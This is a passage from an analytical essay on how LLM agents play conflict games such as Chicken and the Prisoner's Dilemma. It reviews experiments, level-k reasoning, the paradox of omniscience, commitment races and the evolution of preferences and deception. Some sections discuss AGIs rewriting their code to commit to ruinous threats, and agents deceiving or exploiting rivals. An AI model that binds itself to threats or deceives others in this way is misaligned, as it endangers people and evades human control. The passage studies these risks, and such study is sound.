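Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on this index, meaning they chose the risky action in fewer than 9% of rounds. Affonso gives no payoffs for Chicken, so its mixed equilibrium can't be calculated. In the hawk-dove version, however, a 9% rate of fighting is an equilibrium only if the loss from injury is about eleven times the value of the prize. With a prize of 6 and an injury loss of 10, a population that fought 9% of the time would fight far too rarely to be at equilibrium. A newcomer that always fought would average 5.3 there, while one that always yielded would average 2.7.

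Affonso suggests that the caution comes from training that penalises extreme outputs. Caution in today's models would not guarantee a peaceful population if payoffs like these determined which agents spread, because the first aggressive variant would do very well.

Other models are far less cautious. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with freely downloadable weights and 3 to 70 billion parameters. In single rounds of Chicken, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared 96% of the time, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did.

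They do not list their Chicken payoffs either, but the scores allow a rough comparison with the mixed equilibrium, in which daring and swerving earn the same payoff. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible payoff) to 100 (the best), the two Granite models that always swerved scored about 87, and the one that nearly always dared scored 70. The opponents must therefore have dared more often than in equilibrium, so selection within this group would at first favour models that swerve.

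*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied first strikes in a simplified security dilemma, where each side may attack out of fear that the other will. In each period, copies of the same model chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numerical payoffs. Attacking an inactive opponent was best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, as in the hawk-dove game with an injury cost of only 4, so the experiment does not test whether models back down when fighting is worse than yielding.

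There were 320 games, 20 for each model in each condition. The table shows the percentage that ended in an attack.

| Model | Two agents, unknown length | Three agents | Ten periods, announced | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
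| **All models** | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Every game had a limit of ten periods, but only agents in the third condition knew it. Agents who know which period is last can reason back from it, a method called backward induction. An attack in period ten can't be punished later, so both sides expect one. Each then prefers to attack in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Of the 80 games with an announced end, 60 finished in the first period and only one lasted until the tenth. GPT-5.2 was likewise more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

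In the basic condition, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before the agents had interacted. The experiment therefore measures opening moves much more than how agents handle a long relationship. When agents could send messages, first-period attacks fell from 51 games to 33. Agents could read a message only in the following period, so the prospect of talking seems to have reduced these attacks.

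Two features of the design probably encouraged attacks. First, an attack ended the game, so the victim could never hit back, which removed the threat that protects Retaliator. Second, the prompt did not specify whether payoffs add up over the periods. If they do, an attacker gives up a stream of second-best outcomes for one best outcome, as Claude Sonnet wrote in its private notes. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other side does. The GPT-5 notes that Chupilkin quotes compare the outcomes of a single period in this way. So some of the gap between the two models may come from how they read the instructions rather than how aggressive they are.

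### Level-k reasoning

A player that predicts its opponent should do better in these games than one that acts from habit. Level-k theory describes players who predict others by reasoning through a limited number of steps. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

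The usual test of how many steps ahead players reason is the beauty contest, in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players pick 33, level-2 players pick 22 and level-3 players pick 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, but people average about 37.

In Chicken, deeper reasoning does not approach an equilibrium this way. Suppose a level-0 player fights half the time. With a prize of 6 and an injury cost of 10, fighting such a player earns 2 on average and yielding earns 1.5, so level 1 always fights. Level 2 then yields, level 3 fights, and the levels keep alternating and never produce the 60% mixture. Two players at the same level above 0 either both fight or both yield. This alternation would fit the split among the Granite models, in which the middle-sized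 version dares and the other two swerve, but Mammadli and colleagues' results do not confirm it.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger versions guessed lower in the beauty contest, with some exceptions. The largest version guessed 44.4 at every setting, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 and matches none of the usual levels. Teo concludes that these models are static level-k players, meaning they retrieve a habitual depth of reasoning for a type of game and keep it throughout.

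The evidence that they are static comes from a ten-round public goods game. Four players each decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. All gain if everyone contributes, but each player does better by contributing nothing. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

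When Teo stated the others' average contribution and asked for a reply, the largest model matched it about as closely as people do. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt marked the final round, it contributed as much as before in all but one setting.

More capable models do not all behave like this. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Its choices depended heavily on its opponents' moves: it cooperated 93% of the time after they had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after they had defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that depends only on the opponent's previous move and does not require any model of the opponent.

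Selection would also work against Opus's willingness to cooperate at the end of the game. In a population where everyone returns cooperation and never defects first, each player scores 30 over ten rounds of the standard game. A newcomer that defects only in round ten scores 32. Once such newcomers are common, defecting in round nine also raises a player's score, and cooperation breaks down from the last round backward.

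In the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, the models often discussed in their rationales how long the match would last and guessed at the opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning guided the moves. They add that the models could not have recalled the answers from memory, because the literature contained no such contests between language models.

Yet Gemini's largest change, from 85% cooperation to 2%, came after a number in the prompt changed, and defecting when a match will soon end is textbook advice. A model that merely retrieved the usual response to short games, as Teo describes, would have made the same change. A better test would use opponents whose latest moves are identical but whose longer records point to different strategies. A model that reasons about its opponents, rather than following a one-move rule, should treat them differently.

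### Choosing a model to play

Mammadli and colleagues treat the choice of model as a game in its own right. In every round, each side picks a model to play for it without knowing the other side's choice. This resembles selection in a market, where customers switch to whatever has worked.

The best of their automatic selectors used Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each model's average payoff, draws a random value from each distribution and picks the model with the highest draw, so successful models play more often but the others are still tried occasionally. In a game where two firms decide how much to produce, this selector scored 48 out of 100, compared with 73 for using Llama 3.1 8B in every round and 27 for a larger Llama model that chose models based on a record of past rounds.

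These scores gave equal weight to a model's payoff in the game and the price of running it. In Chicken, the 30-billion-parameter Granite model earned a higher payoff than Mistral-Nemo 12B, 87 to 84, but with price included, Mistral-Nemo led 92 to 87. Deployers who chose models by the combined score would spread Mistral-Nemo's way of handling conflict because that model is cheaper to run.

Mammadli and colleagues also estimated that ranking pairs of models correctly 95% of the time takes 20 runs in the production game and 200 in a contest over several battlefields. A single tournament, or one trial per pairing, can therefore reveal large differences between models but can't reliably rank models that perform similarly.

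### Prompts, familiar games and model age

How often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated varied widely across three of these studies. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, its cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 93%. The neutral programs it wrote for Zúñiga Bolívar's study cooperated with each other in every round. When it chose move by move in Affonso's games, where the final round was announced, it returned an opponent's cooperation only 54% of the time. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that the language of the prompt sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did.

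The Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears many times in models' training data, along with advice on how to play it. One of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompts disguised the game as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided game-theory vocabulary. When aggressive programs started in the majority and there were no errors, they took over more often with this prompt for all four models. The rate rose from 12% to 32% for Claude and from 24% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's cooperative programs scored a perfect 3.00 against each other with the plain prompt but only 2.57 with the disguised one. Good results in the textbook version may therefore overstate how well models would sustain cooperation in an unfamiliar setting.

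Differences between companies' models do not last either. Payne and Alloui-Cros found Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's trusting, and Zúñiga Bolívar regards his results as independent support. But in Affonso's data, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Size accounts for part of this gap, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

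Comparisons between models from the same company can also mislead. Affonso reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 40%. But Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also faced other models, including habitual defectors. Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku's 50%. Some of that difference arose because a cooperative player draws cooperation from partners that reciprocate, and some came from the choice of opponents.

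The newest commercial models in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, already have successors. Upgrading a model can change an agent's behaviour more abruptly than gradual selection would. By Affonso's figures, a company that replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5 Mini would have seen its agent's cooperation rate fall from 50% to 6%.

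## Prediction and commitment in Chicken

In Chicken, an agent that predicts its rival's move can end up with nothing, while a rival that is easy to predict can take the whole prize. In most contests, by contrast, an agent gains by predicting its rival. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* points out that a player who can predict the other's choice wins this game.

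### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, studied this problem in games between a person and an all-knowing being. The same argument applies to any agent that predicts well enough. It needs four premises:

- Foresight: whatever the rival does, the predictor will have foreseen it.
- Best reply: the predictor chooses the action that pays it most against the choice it foresees.
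- Awareness: the rival knows about the predictor's foresight and how it will reply.
- Finality: each side chooses once and cannot change its choice afterwards.

In the running example, the prize is worth 6 and an injury subtracts 10 from a player's payoff. If the rival stands firm, the predictor foresees this and can either fight for −2 or yield for 0. It yields, and the rival gets 6. If the rival gives way, the predictor foresees that too and takes the prize, so the rival gets 0. The rival therefore stands firm, and the predictor gets 0 even though it predicts correctly and chooses its best response.

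A good predictor should hide its ability, because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to stand firm more often than usual. Once the rival knows, it should want the predictions to be accurate.

Brams found six games open to the paradox among the 78 distinct games with two players, two strategies per player and no ties between outcomes. All six have two pure-strategy equilibria. In Chicken, each player prefers a different equilibrium, and a player whose opponent always makes the best reply can choose the one it prefers.

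The foresight need not be perfect. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) analyses a predictor that is right with probability p and acts on its prediction. The rival knows p but not the prediction. In the running example, the paper's method gives the rival an expected payoff of 6p − 2(1 − p) for standing firm and 3(1 − p) for giving way. Standing firm is better once p exceeds 5/11, or about 45%, so the rival will stand firm against any predictor that is right more than half the time.

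In general the threshold is C/(2V + C), which rises with the cost of injury. If that cost is 60, the rival stands firm only when p exceeds 83%. The rival therefore yields to a predictor that is right 80% of the time, and the predictor averages 5.4. At 90% accuracy, the rival stands firm, and the predictor's occasional mistakes lead to very damaging fights. If the predictor keeps acting on its predictions, it averages −2.7. It would do better to ignore them and always yield, but it would still do much worse than at 80% accuracy.

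Prediction is an advantage in some other conflicts. Brams and Kilgour found eight games in which an accurate enough predictor stabilizes a cooperative outcome that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. They use one of these games to explain the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many analysts have treated as Chicken. In their version, the United States preferred to bomb the Soviet missiles if the Soviet Union kept them, and to stop at a blockade if it withdrew them. A Soviet leader who expected the Americans to predict his choice would do best to withdraw the missiles. Brams and Kilgour infer this ranking from a few statements by the participants, so the history is open to dispute. The comparison still shows that prediction is a handicap in Chicken only because the predictor's best reply to firmness is to yield.

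### Objections to the argument

Brams's own solution was to let players take turns changing their choices, so that the loser can move through an outcome that is bad for both to the one it likes best. In the running example, a predictor that has yielded could switch to standing firm. Its rival would then face −2 and prefer to retreat for 0. This works only if the two sides can break off a fight before it does lasting damage, which drivers who have crashed cannot do. *Game theory and omniscience* (Jordan, 2023) argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses a strategy once. Jordan seems right about those games, since Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules.

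Allan Gibbard questioned a form of the foresight premise in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). A player who predicts an opponent by working out what it is rational to do may accept "if I am going to drive straight, my opponent expects it", because both would have reached the same conclusion. But it does not follow that if the player were to drive straight, the opponent would have expected it and would swerve.

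Gibbard compares this to the case of a person who is good at arithmetic, has won prizes of $58 and $67, and must pick the correct total from a list to collect them. The winner can reasonably think, "If I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." But that is no reason to mark $130, because marking it would not change the sum. In Chicken, two drivers who both make this mistake drive straight and crash.

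This objection is weaker when an agent predicts a program by running a copy of it. If the program had stood firm, the copy would have too, and the predictor would have known. Foresight is therefore a more realistic assumption for software than for people.

*Playing with God*, a review of Brams's work in the magazine *Open*, objects that he simplifies the conflict between foreknowledge and free will by assuming that God gives people free will. A similar difficulty for software has a practical answer. A program cannot surprise a rival that has already simulated it, but whoever wrote or trained it could have anticipated the simulation and made the program stand firm.

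The argument also has a problem when both sides try to predict each other. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which both players jump and land on one foot. One robot tries to make their feet match, the other tries to make them differ, and each can read the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, their feet would have to both match and differ, which is impossible, so at least one robot must fail to predict the other in time. A robot could hide its choice from a powerful enough observer by using true randomness or a calculation the observer cannot see, but not by using a calculation that merely imitates randomness.

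In Chicken, both sides can predict each other correctly if one stands firm and the other yields. But the premises no longer determine which side yields. Each has a reason to stand firm and rely on the other to yield in response. If both stand firm, they fight, and if each waits for the other to decide first, neither decides.

### Predictors in a population

A population makes it possible to see what prediction is worth once it spreads. Add to the Hawks and Doves a Predictor that yields to Hawks, takes the prize from Doves and, by assumption, shares with other Predictors. With V = 6 and C = 10, the payoffs are:

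| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Predictor** | 0 | 6 | 3 |

A Predictor scores the same as a Dove against Hawks and 3 points more against everyone else, so Doves die out. Hawks survive because they take the whole prize from Predictors, just as they did from Doves. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 6 − 8h regardless of the mix of Doves and Predictors. Once the Doves are gone, a Predictor earns 3(1 − h). These payoffs are equal at h = 0.6.

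The population therefore settles at 60% Hawks and 40% Predictors, with an average payoff of 1.2. The Hawk share and the average payoff are the same as they were with Doves, and Hawks fight each other just as often. The first Predictors earn 2.4, but this advantage comes entirely from meeting Doves and disappears once the Doves are gone. If Hawks already make up 60% of the population when Predictors arrive, their share stays at 60% while Predictors replace Doves.

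This result assumes that two Predictors who meet get an average of 3 each, whether by sharing the prize, tossing a coin or following a convention about who yields. That is the most they can average from a prize of 6, yet Predictors still leave the population no better off. If two Predictors fight instead, each gets −2. Doves, who yield to Predictors and get 0, can then survive. The population settles at about 71% Hawks, 12% Doves and 18% Predictors, with an average payoff of only 0.35.

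Dropping the best-reply premise makes a bigger difference. Suppose that Predictors fight Hawks, but still take the prize from Doves and share with each other. They do as well as Hawks against Hawks and Doves, and against Predictors they get 3 while Hawks get −2. In a population of Hawks and Doves, they gradually replace both, and the average payoff rises to 3. But a Predictor loses 2 points in each fight with a Hawk, a loss it could avoid by yielding. An agent that chose the best reply in every contest would always yield to Hawks, so these Predictors must somehow bind themselves in advance to fight.

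### The race to commit

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future choices, and it influences others only if they learn of it. A driver in Chicken could make one by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and an AI agent might make one by rewriting its own code and letting rivals read it. An agent that has committed never to yield avoids the paradox of omniscience, but its rivals can make the same commitment.

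*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents may therefore race to commit. It concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they themselves yield to any threat they believe. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does.

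An agent comes second, regardless of clock time, if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because it will then adapt to it. This includes learning by prediction, so an agent has a reason to commit before it thinks much about its rivals. Agents would do better as a group if they learned about the world and each other before binding themselves, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less.

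If neither agent knows whether the other has committed, commitment only moves the contest to an earlier stage. The decision to commit is itself a hawk-dove game, in which committing is Hawk and staying uncommitted is Dove. With the running payoffs, agents in the mixed equilibrium commit 60% of the time, so 36% of pairs end up in a fight.

The same thing can happen to agents that mean to be fair. Kokotajlo describes two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullying severely, and only later discover that they define it differently. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

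Suppose the two agents are dividing 10 units of a resource, and one of them can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 6⅔ to the agent that can use everything and 3⅓ to the other. If each agent follows the solution that favours it, they demand 11⅔ units in total. Each then treats the other as a bully, and they go to war.

People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but Kokotajlo argues that AGIs might, because an AGI could simply alter its code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can. It may also be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for its reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly fights, especially where there is no authority over them. He presents his claims as weakly held and is not certain that the problem is big.

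### Refusing unfair demands at random

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If someone demands $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would earn slightly less on average than the $5 from a fair demand (6 × 5/6 = 5). By the same rule, he would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Making the demand earlier or committing to it doesn't raise its expected value.

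Someone who always accepted the demand for $6 would keep $4, while Yudkowsky's rule, which sometimes refuses, yields an average of about $3.33. The loss is worthwhile if it leads others to make fair demands, but a rival that committed itself without considering the reply will demand $6 anyway. Both sides then get nothing about one time in six.

In the running hawk-dove game, the equivalent is to share with anyone who will share, and to yield to a Hawk slightly less than 62.5% of the time. The Hawk then averages just under the 3 it could have had by sharing. The refuser loses about 0.75 on average against a Hawk, compared with 2 for a Retaliator.

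Refusing Hawks at the minimum rate leads to fewer fights than always retaliating, but it is a more fragile deterrent. Retaliators can keep Hawks out even when more than half of the population are Doves. If everyone else refuses only at the minimum rate, even a few Doves can make attacking worthwhile, because a Hawk gets the full 6 from each of them. The rate needed to keep Hawks out therefore depends on how many others give in. If 20% of the population are Doves, the rest must fight Hawks at least 47% of the time.

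The rule also assumes that the agents roughly agree on what is fair. If two agents dividing 10 units each believe they deserve 6, each thinks the other deserves only 4. When one demands 6, the other accepts slightly less than 4/6 of the time, so about a third of their deals fail. This is much better than certain conflict, and smaller disagreements cause fewer failures, but both agents still lose value even though each thinks it is being reasonable.

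Kokotajlo largely agreed that agents deserving to be called rational would handle such cases well. Yudkowsky's rule is not the behaviour that worried him, because an agent that looked only at consequences would accept $4 over nothing. But he doubted whether the AGIs people actually build will follow such a rule. Standard accounts of rationality recommend a best reply to whatever the opponent does. This works well in many settings, so an AGI might learn it early and already be caught in a race by the time it could adopt something better.

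He later became more optimistic because many agents will have acquired defences against exploitation, and bullying them mostly leads to fights. He also suggested that an AGI could put off thinking about hostile agents' commitments until it had worked out a good way to bargain.

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less sure that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had no such theory, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

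### Policies fixed in advance

One proposed general approach is for agents to be updateless. An updateless agent uses the beliefs it held before it learned anything to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. It follows this policy even when breaking it would bring a better outcome. Such an agent could decide in advance to refuse unfair demands, and nothing it learned later would change that decision. Kokotajlo saw a danger in this because becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once.

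Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that choosing policies in advance does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this but answered that the difficulty lies in deciding which information the agent's future actions should depend on. If they depend on what its rival does, the agent can make the best reply, but the rival may exploit this. Ignoring the rival's actions prevents that kind of exploitation but risks a fight. Which is better depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may commit to policies that clash.

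Under the running payoffs, the outcome can depend heavily on those beliefs. Suppose an agent must choose in advance between always standing firm and a flexible policy that yields to a firm rival but shares with a flexible one. If it thinks the rival is flexible with probability z, its expected payoff is 6z − 2(1 − z) from standing firm and 3z from being flexible, so standing firm is better when z exceeds 40%. Two agents that each see a 50% chance that the other is flexible will therefore both stand firm and get −2 each. If each had put the chance at 30%, they would have shared and got 3 each. Both pairs choose the best policy given their beliefs, but the more pessimistic pair does better.

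A commenter on Soto's post suggested that agents should fix their policies only with respect to what they observe, and always act on the results of their own reasoning. Such agents would never have a motive to avoid thinking. Soto replied that this works well if everyone does it, but that others may see an advantage in exploiting agents that respond to whatever they work out.

Soto also rejects the general argument that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to find a solution. Getting better at Go makes it easier for a machine to beat humans, but not to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks reaching efficient outcomes with other agents is like playing against a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a little more for themselves. Cooperation may improve faster than trickery, but this needs its own argument. He still considers it likely that almost all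 deliberation is mostly safe, because of the values and habits of thought he expects agents to have.

### Committing before looking

A more confident answer came in an April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents don't have to hurry. An agent needs to commit before it reads or simulates the other side's commitment, and before its own deliberations become too long for others to simulate. Until then, it can avoid looking at the other side and think as carefully as it likes.

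Both agents may still commit to too much, so the post adds a penalty that grows with the conflict between their demands. Suppose two agents dividing a pie each commit to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each, the first penalty brings them down to 49%, and further rounds of punishment leave them with 47%. If both claim 50 + e per cent, each ends up with 50 − 3e per cent, so small overlaps do little damage, but claims of 60% would leave each side with only 20%.

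The extra half-point penalty discourages bluffing. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting another that asked for only 30%. If it was wrong, the other agent would cut it down to 49%, which is all it could have had anyway. With the penalty, an agent whose excessive demand fails ends up with less than that.

Within four days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that refuses to back down might make an exception for rivals that committed before they could have known about the exception. Giving in to those rivals avoids a fight and doesn't seem to encourage others to become like them, since they didn't know they would be exempt. But if agents generally make this exception, a rival that commits early and without thinking wins, and the race may begin again. The author also became less sure that an agent could think carefully about its own commitment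 without accurately imagining the other side's. The graduated penalty might survive, and it could keep a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

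## When preferences can be seen or disguised

An agent that would rather fight than yield will fight, and a rival that knows this has reason to give way. Visible preferences can therefore serve as commitments, even if the agent makes no promise and doesn't rewrite its code. This raises the questions of which preferences would survive selection and whether agents would gain by faking them.

### Selection on preferences

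Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. In this approach, selection acts on what agents want, rather than directly on what they do as in the ordinary hawk-dove model. Each agent has a subjective utility function, which ranks outcomes, and it chooses the action that ranks best against the opponent it meets. The game's material payoffs then determine how many copies are made of each set of preferences. An agent may care about revenge or its rival's welfare, which earns it nothing directly, and still multiply because of how others treat it.

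Training an AI agent may have the same two layers. Reward determines which changes to the agent persist, but the trained agent acts on whatever aims it acquired during training.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible utility function and asked which outcomes would be stable. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, is stable.

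In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is the only candidate for a stable outcome when preferences are visible, and mutual defection is stable when they are hidden. In the running hawk-dove game, the candidate with visible preferences is sharing, which gives each player 3. With hidden preferences, it is a mixture of 60% Hawks, which gives each player an average of 1.2.

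Hidden preferences favour the Nash equilibrium because an agent that cannot tell opponents apart must treat them all alike. Whatever its preferences, such an agent earns the highest material payoff by playing a best reply to the average opponent, as agents that care only about material payoffs do. Visible preferences let agents treat each opponent differently, which makes another kind of invasion possible.

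### The secret handshake

Robson described this invasion in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Suppose that everyone in a population defects and earns 1. A few newcomers carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoff. They cooperate with anyone who shows the signal and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 against defectors, as defectors do, but 3 when they meet each other. If newcomers make up a share e of the population, they average 1 + 2e, which is more than the defectors' 1 however small e is, so they take over.

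Once they have, an impostor can give the handshake and then defect. It earns 5 against an honest handshaker, while honest handshakers earn 3 against each other. If impostors make up a share y of the population, they average 5 − 4y and honest handshakers average 3 − 3y. The impostors' lead of 2 − y is always positive, so they replace the honest handshakers completely. Everyone then gives the signal and defects, and the average payoff is back to 1.

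Robson concluded that in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a handshake can bring about cooperation only temporarily. It works better in a coordination game, where both agents gain by making the same choice and gain more from one choice than the other. An impostor gains nothing in that game, because the better outcome is already an equilibrium. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can retaliate, Robson thought the argument implied that cooperation would inevitably evolve in the end.

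The return to defection need not last either, since a new group can invent a different signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya studied this cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), using a signal that reduces the sender's payoff. They found that as mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. The 2001 journal version, published under the same title, has the weaker result that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. There was generally more cooperation when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when cheating a cooperator gained little, although in some cases a larger reward for cheating increased cooperation.

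If using the handshake lowers a newcomer's payoff by s, newcomers average 1 + 2e − s, so they beat defectors only once their share, e, exceeds s/2. If s is 0.1, they must make up more than 5% of the population. Newcomers also need an unused signal to agree on, and a population that already uses every possible message leaves none.

Agents can use each other's preferences as a signal, even if they see them only some of the time. Suppose each newcomer independently recognises the other with probability p, and cooperates only if it does. Two newcomers then average 1 + 3p − p², which for any positive p is more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. At p = 10% they average 1.29. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma of this kind, in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive chance of observing preferences.

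Visible preferences do less to make outcomes fair between separate groups. Tu and Juang extended the analysis to interactions in which the agents always come from different populations, such as buyers and sellers. With two populations, a strict Nash equilibrium is stable at every degree of visibility if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The hawk-dove game has such an equilibrium, in which group A always takes the prize and group B always yields. If humans and AI agents settled into this kind of split, learning what the other side wants would not by itself undo it.

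### Deception at a price

The handshake fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because impostors can fake it without giving up any payoff. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), selection acts on the ability to deceive as well as on preferences. Each agent in the model has a utility function and a level of sophistication. Level n reduces the agent's material payoff by k(n), which is zero at the lowest level and rises with n.

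When two agents with different levels of sophistication meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with probability q. The deceiver then sees its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The opponent picks the action it likes best given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their subjective preferences.

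This is a very strong form of deception, yet Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable. An outcome is efficient here if it maximizes the two players' total material payoff. "Almost all" excludes games in which different outcomes happen to give equal payoffs or totals.

The proof extends the secret handshake. Suppose some type of agent plays inefficiently against its own kind. A newcomer with the same level of sophistication and nearly the same preferences can copy that type's behaviour towards everyone else and play efficiently with fellow newcomers. It bears the same penalty for sophistication but gets higher payoffs, so it invades. Now suppose that every type plays efficiently with its own kind but two types do badly with each other. If one becomes slightly more common, it meets its own kind more often, gets higher payoffs and grows further,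 so the mixture is unstable. Only a population in which everyone plays efficiently with everyone avoids both problems. Sophistication brings no benefit in such a population, so all its members have the lowest level.

Such a naive and cooperative population is an obvious target. Let g be the most that an agent could gain by deviating while everyone else plays the efficient action. A deceiver of level n gains g with probability q(n, 1) and always pays k(n), so it does better than the naive residents if g·q(n, 1) > k(n). Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as

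c = the lowest value of k(n)/q(n, 1) over all levels above the first.

If players also have an action that holds an opponent below the efficient payoff, the efficient outcome is stable exactly when g is at most c.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, so g is 2. Players can punish by defecting, which limits the other player to at most 1. Suppose the only available sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and lets it deceive a naive agent 20% of the time. Then c is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and a deceiver averages 3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.9, which is less than 3, so cooperation is stable. If the success rate rises to 40%, c falls to 1.25 and a deceiver averages 3.3, so cooperation is no longer stable.

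Mutual defection is also unstable because it is inefficient, so the game has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods when agents of different sophistication coexist and play inefficiently. The result that only efficient outcomes can be stable therefore does not guarantee that a population will play efficiently, since it may never reach a stable outcome.

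The running hawk-dove game is an exception to the general theorem, because sharing and one-sided yielding both give a total of 6. But the condition on g and c still determines when a population in which everyone takes the same action is stable. For sharing, g is 3, since a Hawk takes 6 from a Dove, so a population of Doves is stable only if the effective cost of deception is at least 3. For the ownership convention, g is 0, because neither the owner nor the intruder gains by breaking it, so it remains stable however low that cost is.

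Heller and Mohlin also considered preferences that depend on who the opponent is. In hawk-dove games, they found stable populations in which agents cooperate only with their own type and more sophisticated types exploit less sophisticated ones, though their sophistication also lowers their own payoff more. Using the running numbers, suppose equals share the prize, a more sophisticated agent always takes all 6 from a less sophisticated one, and each extra level lowers an agent's payoff by 1. All levels in use then earn the same only when the agents are spread over the first six, and everyone averages at most 1. Although nobody fights, agents do worse than in the mixture of Hawks and Doves because they lose so much payoff to the sophistication they use to outwit each other.

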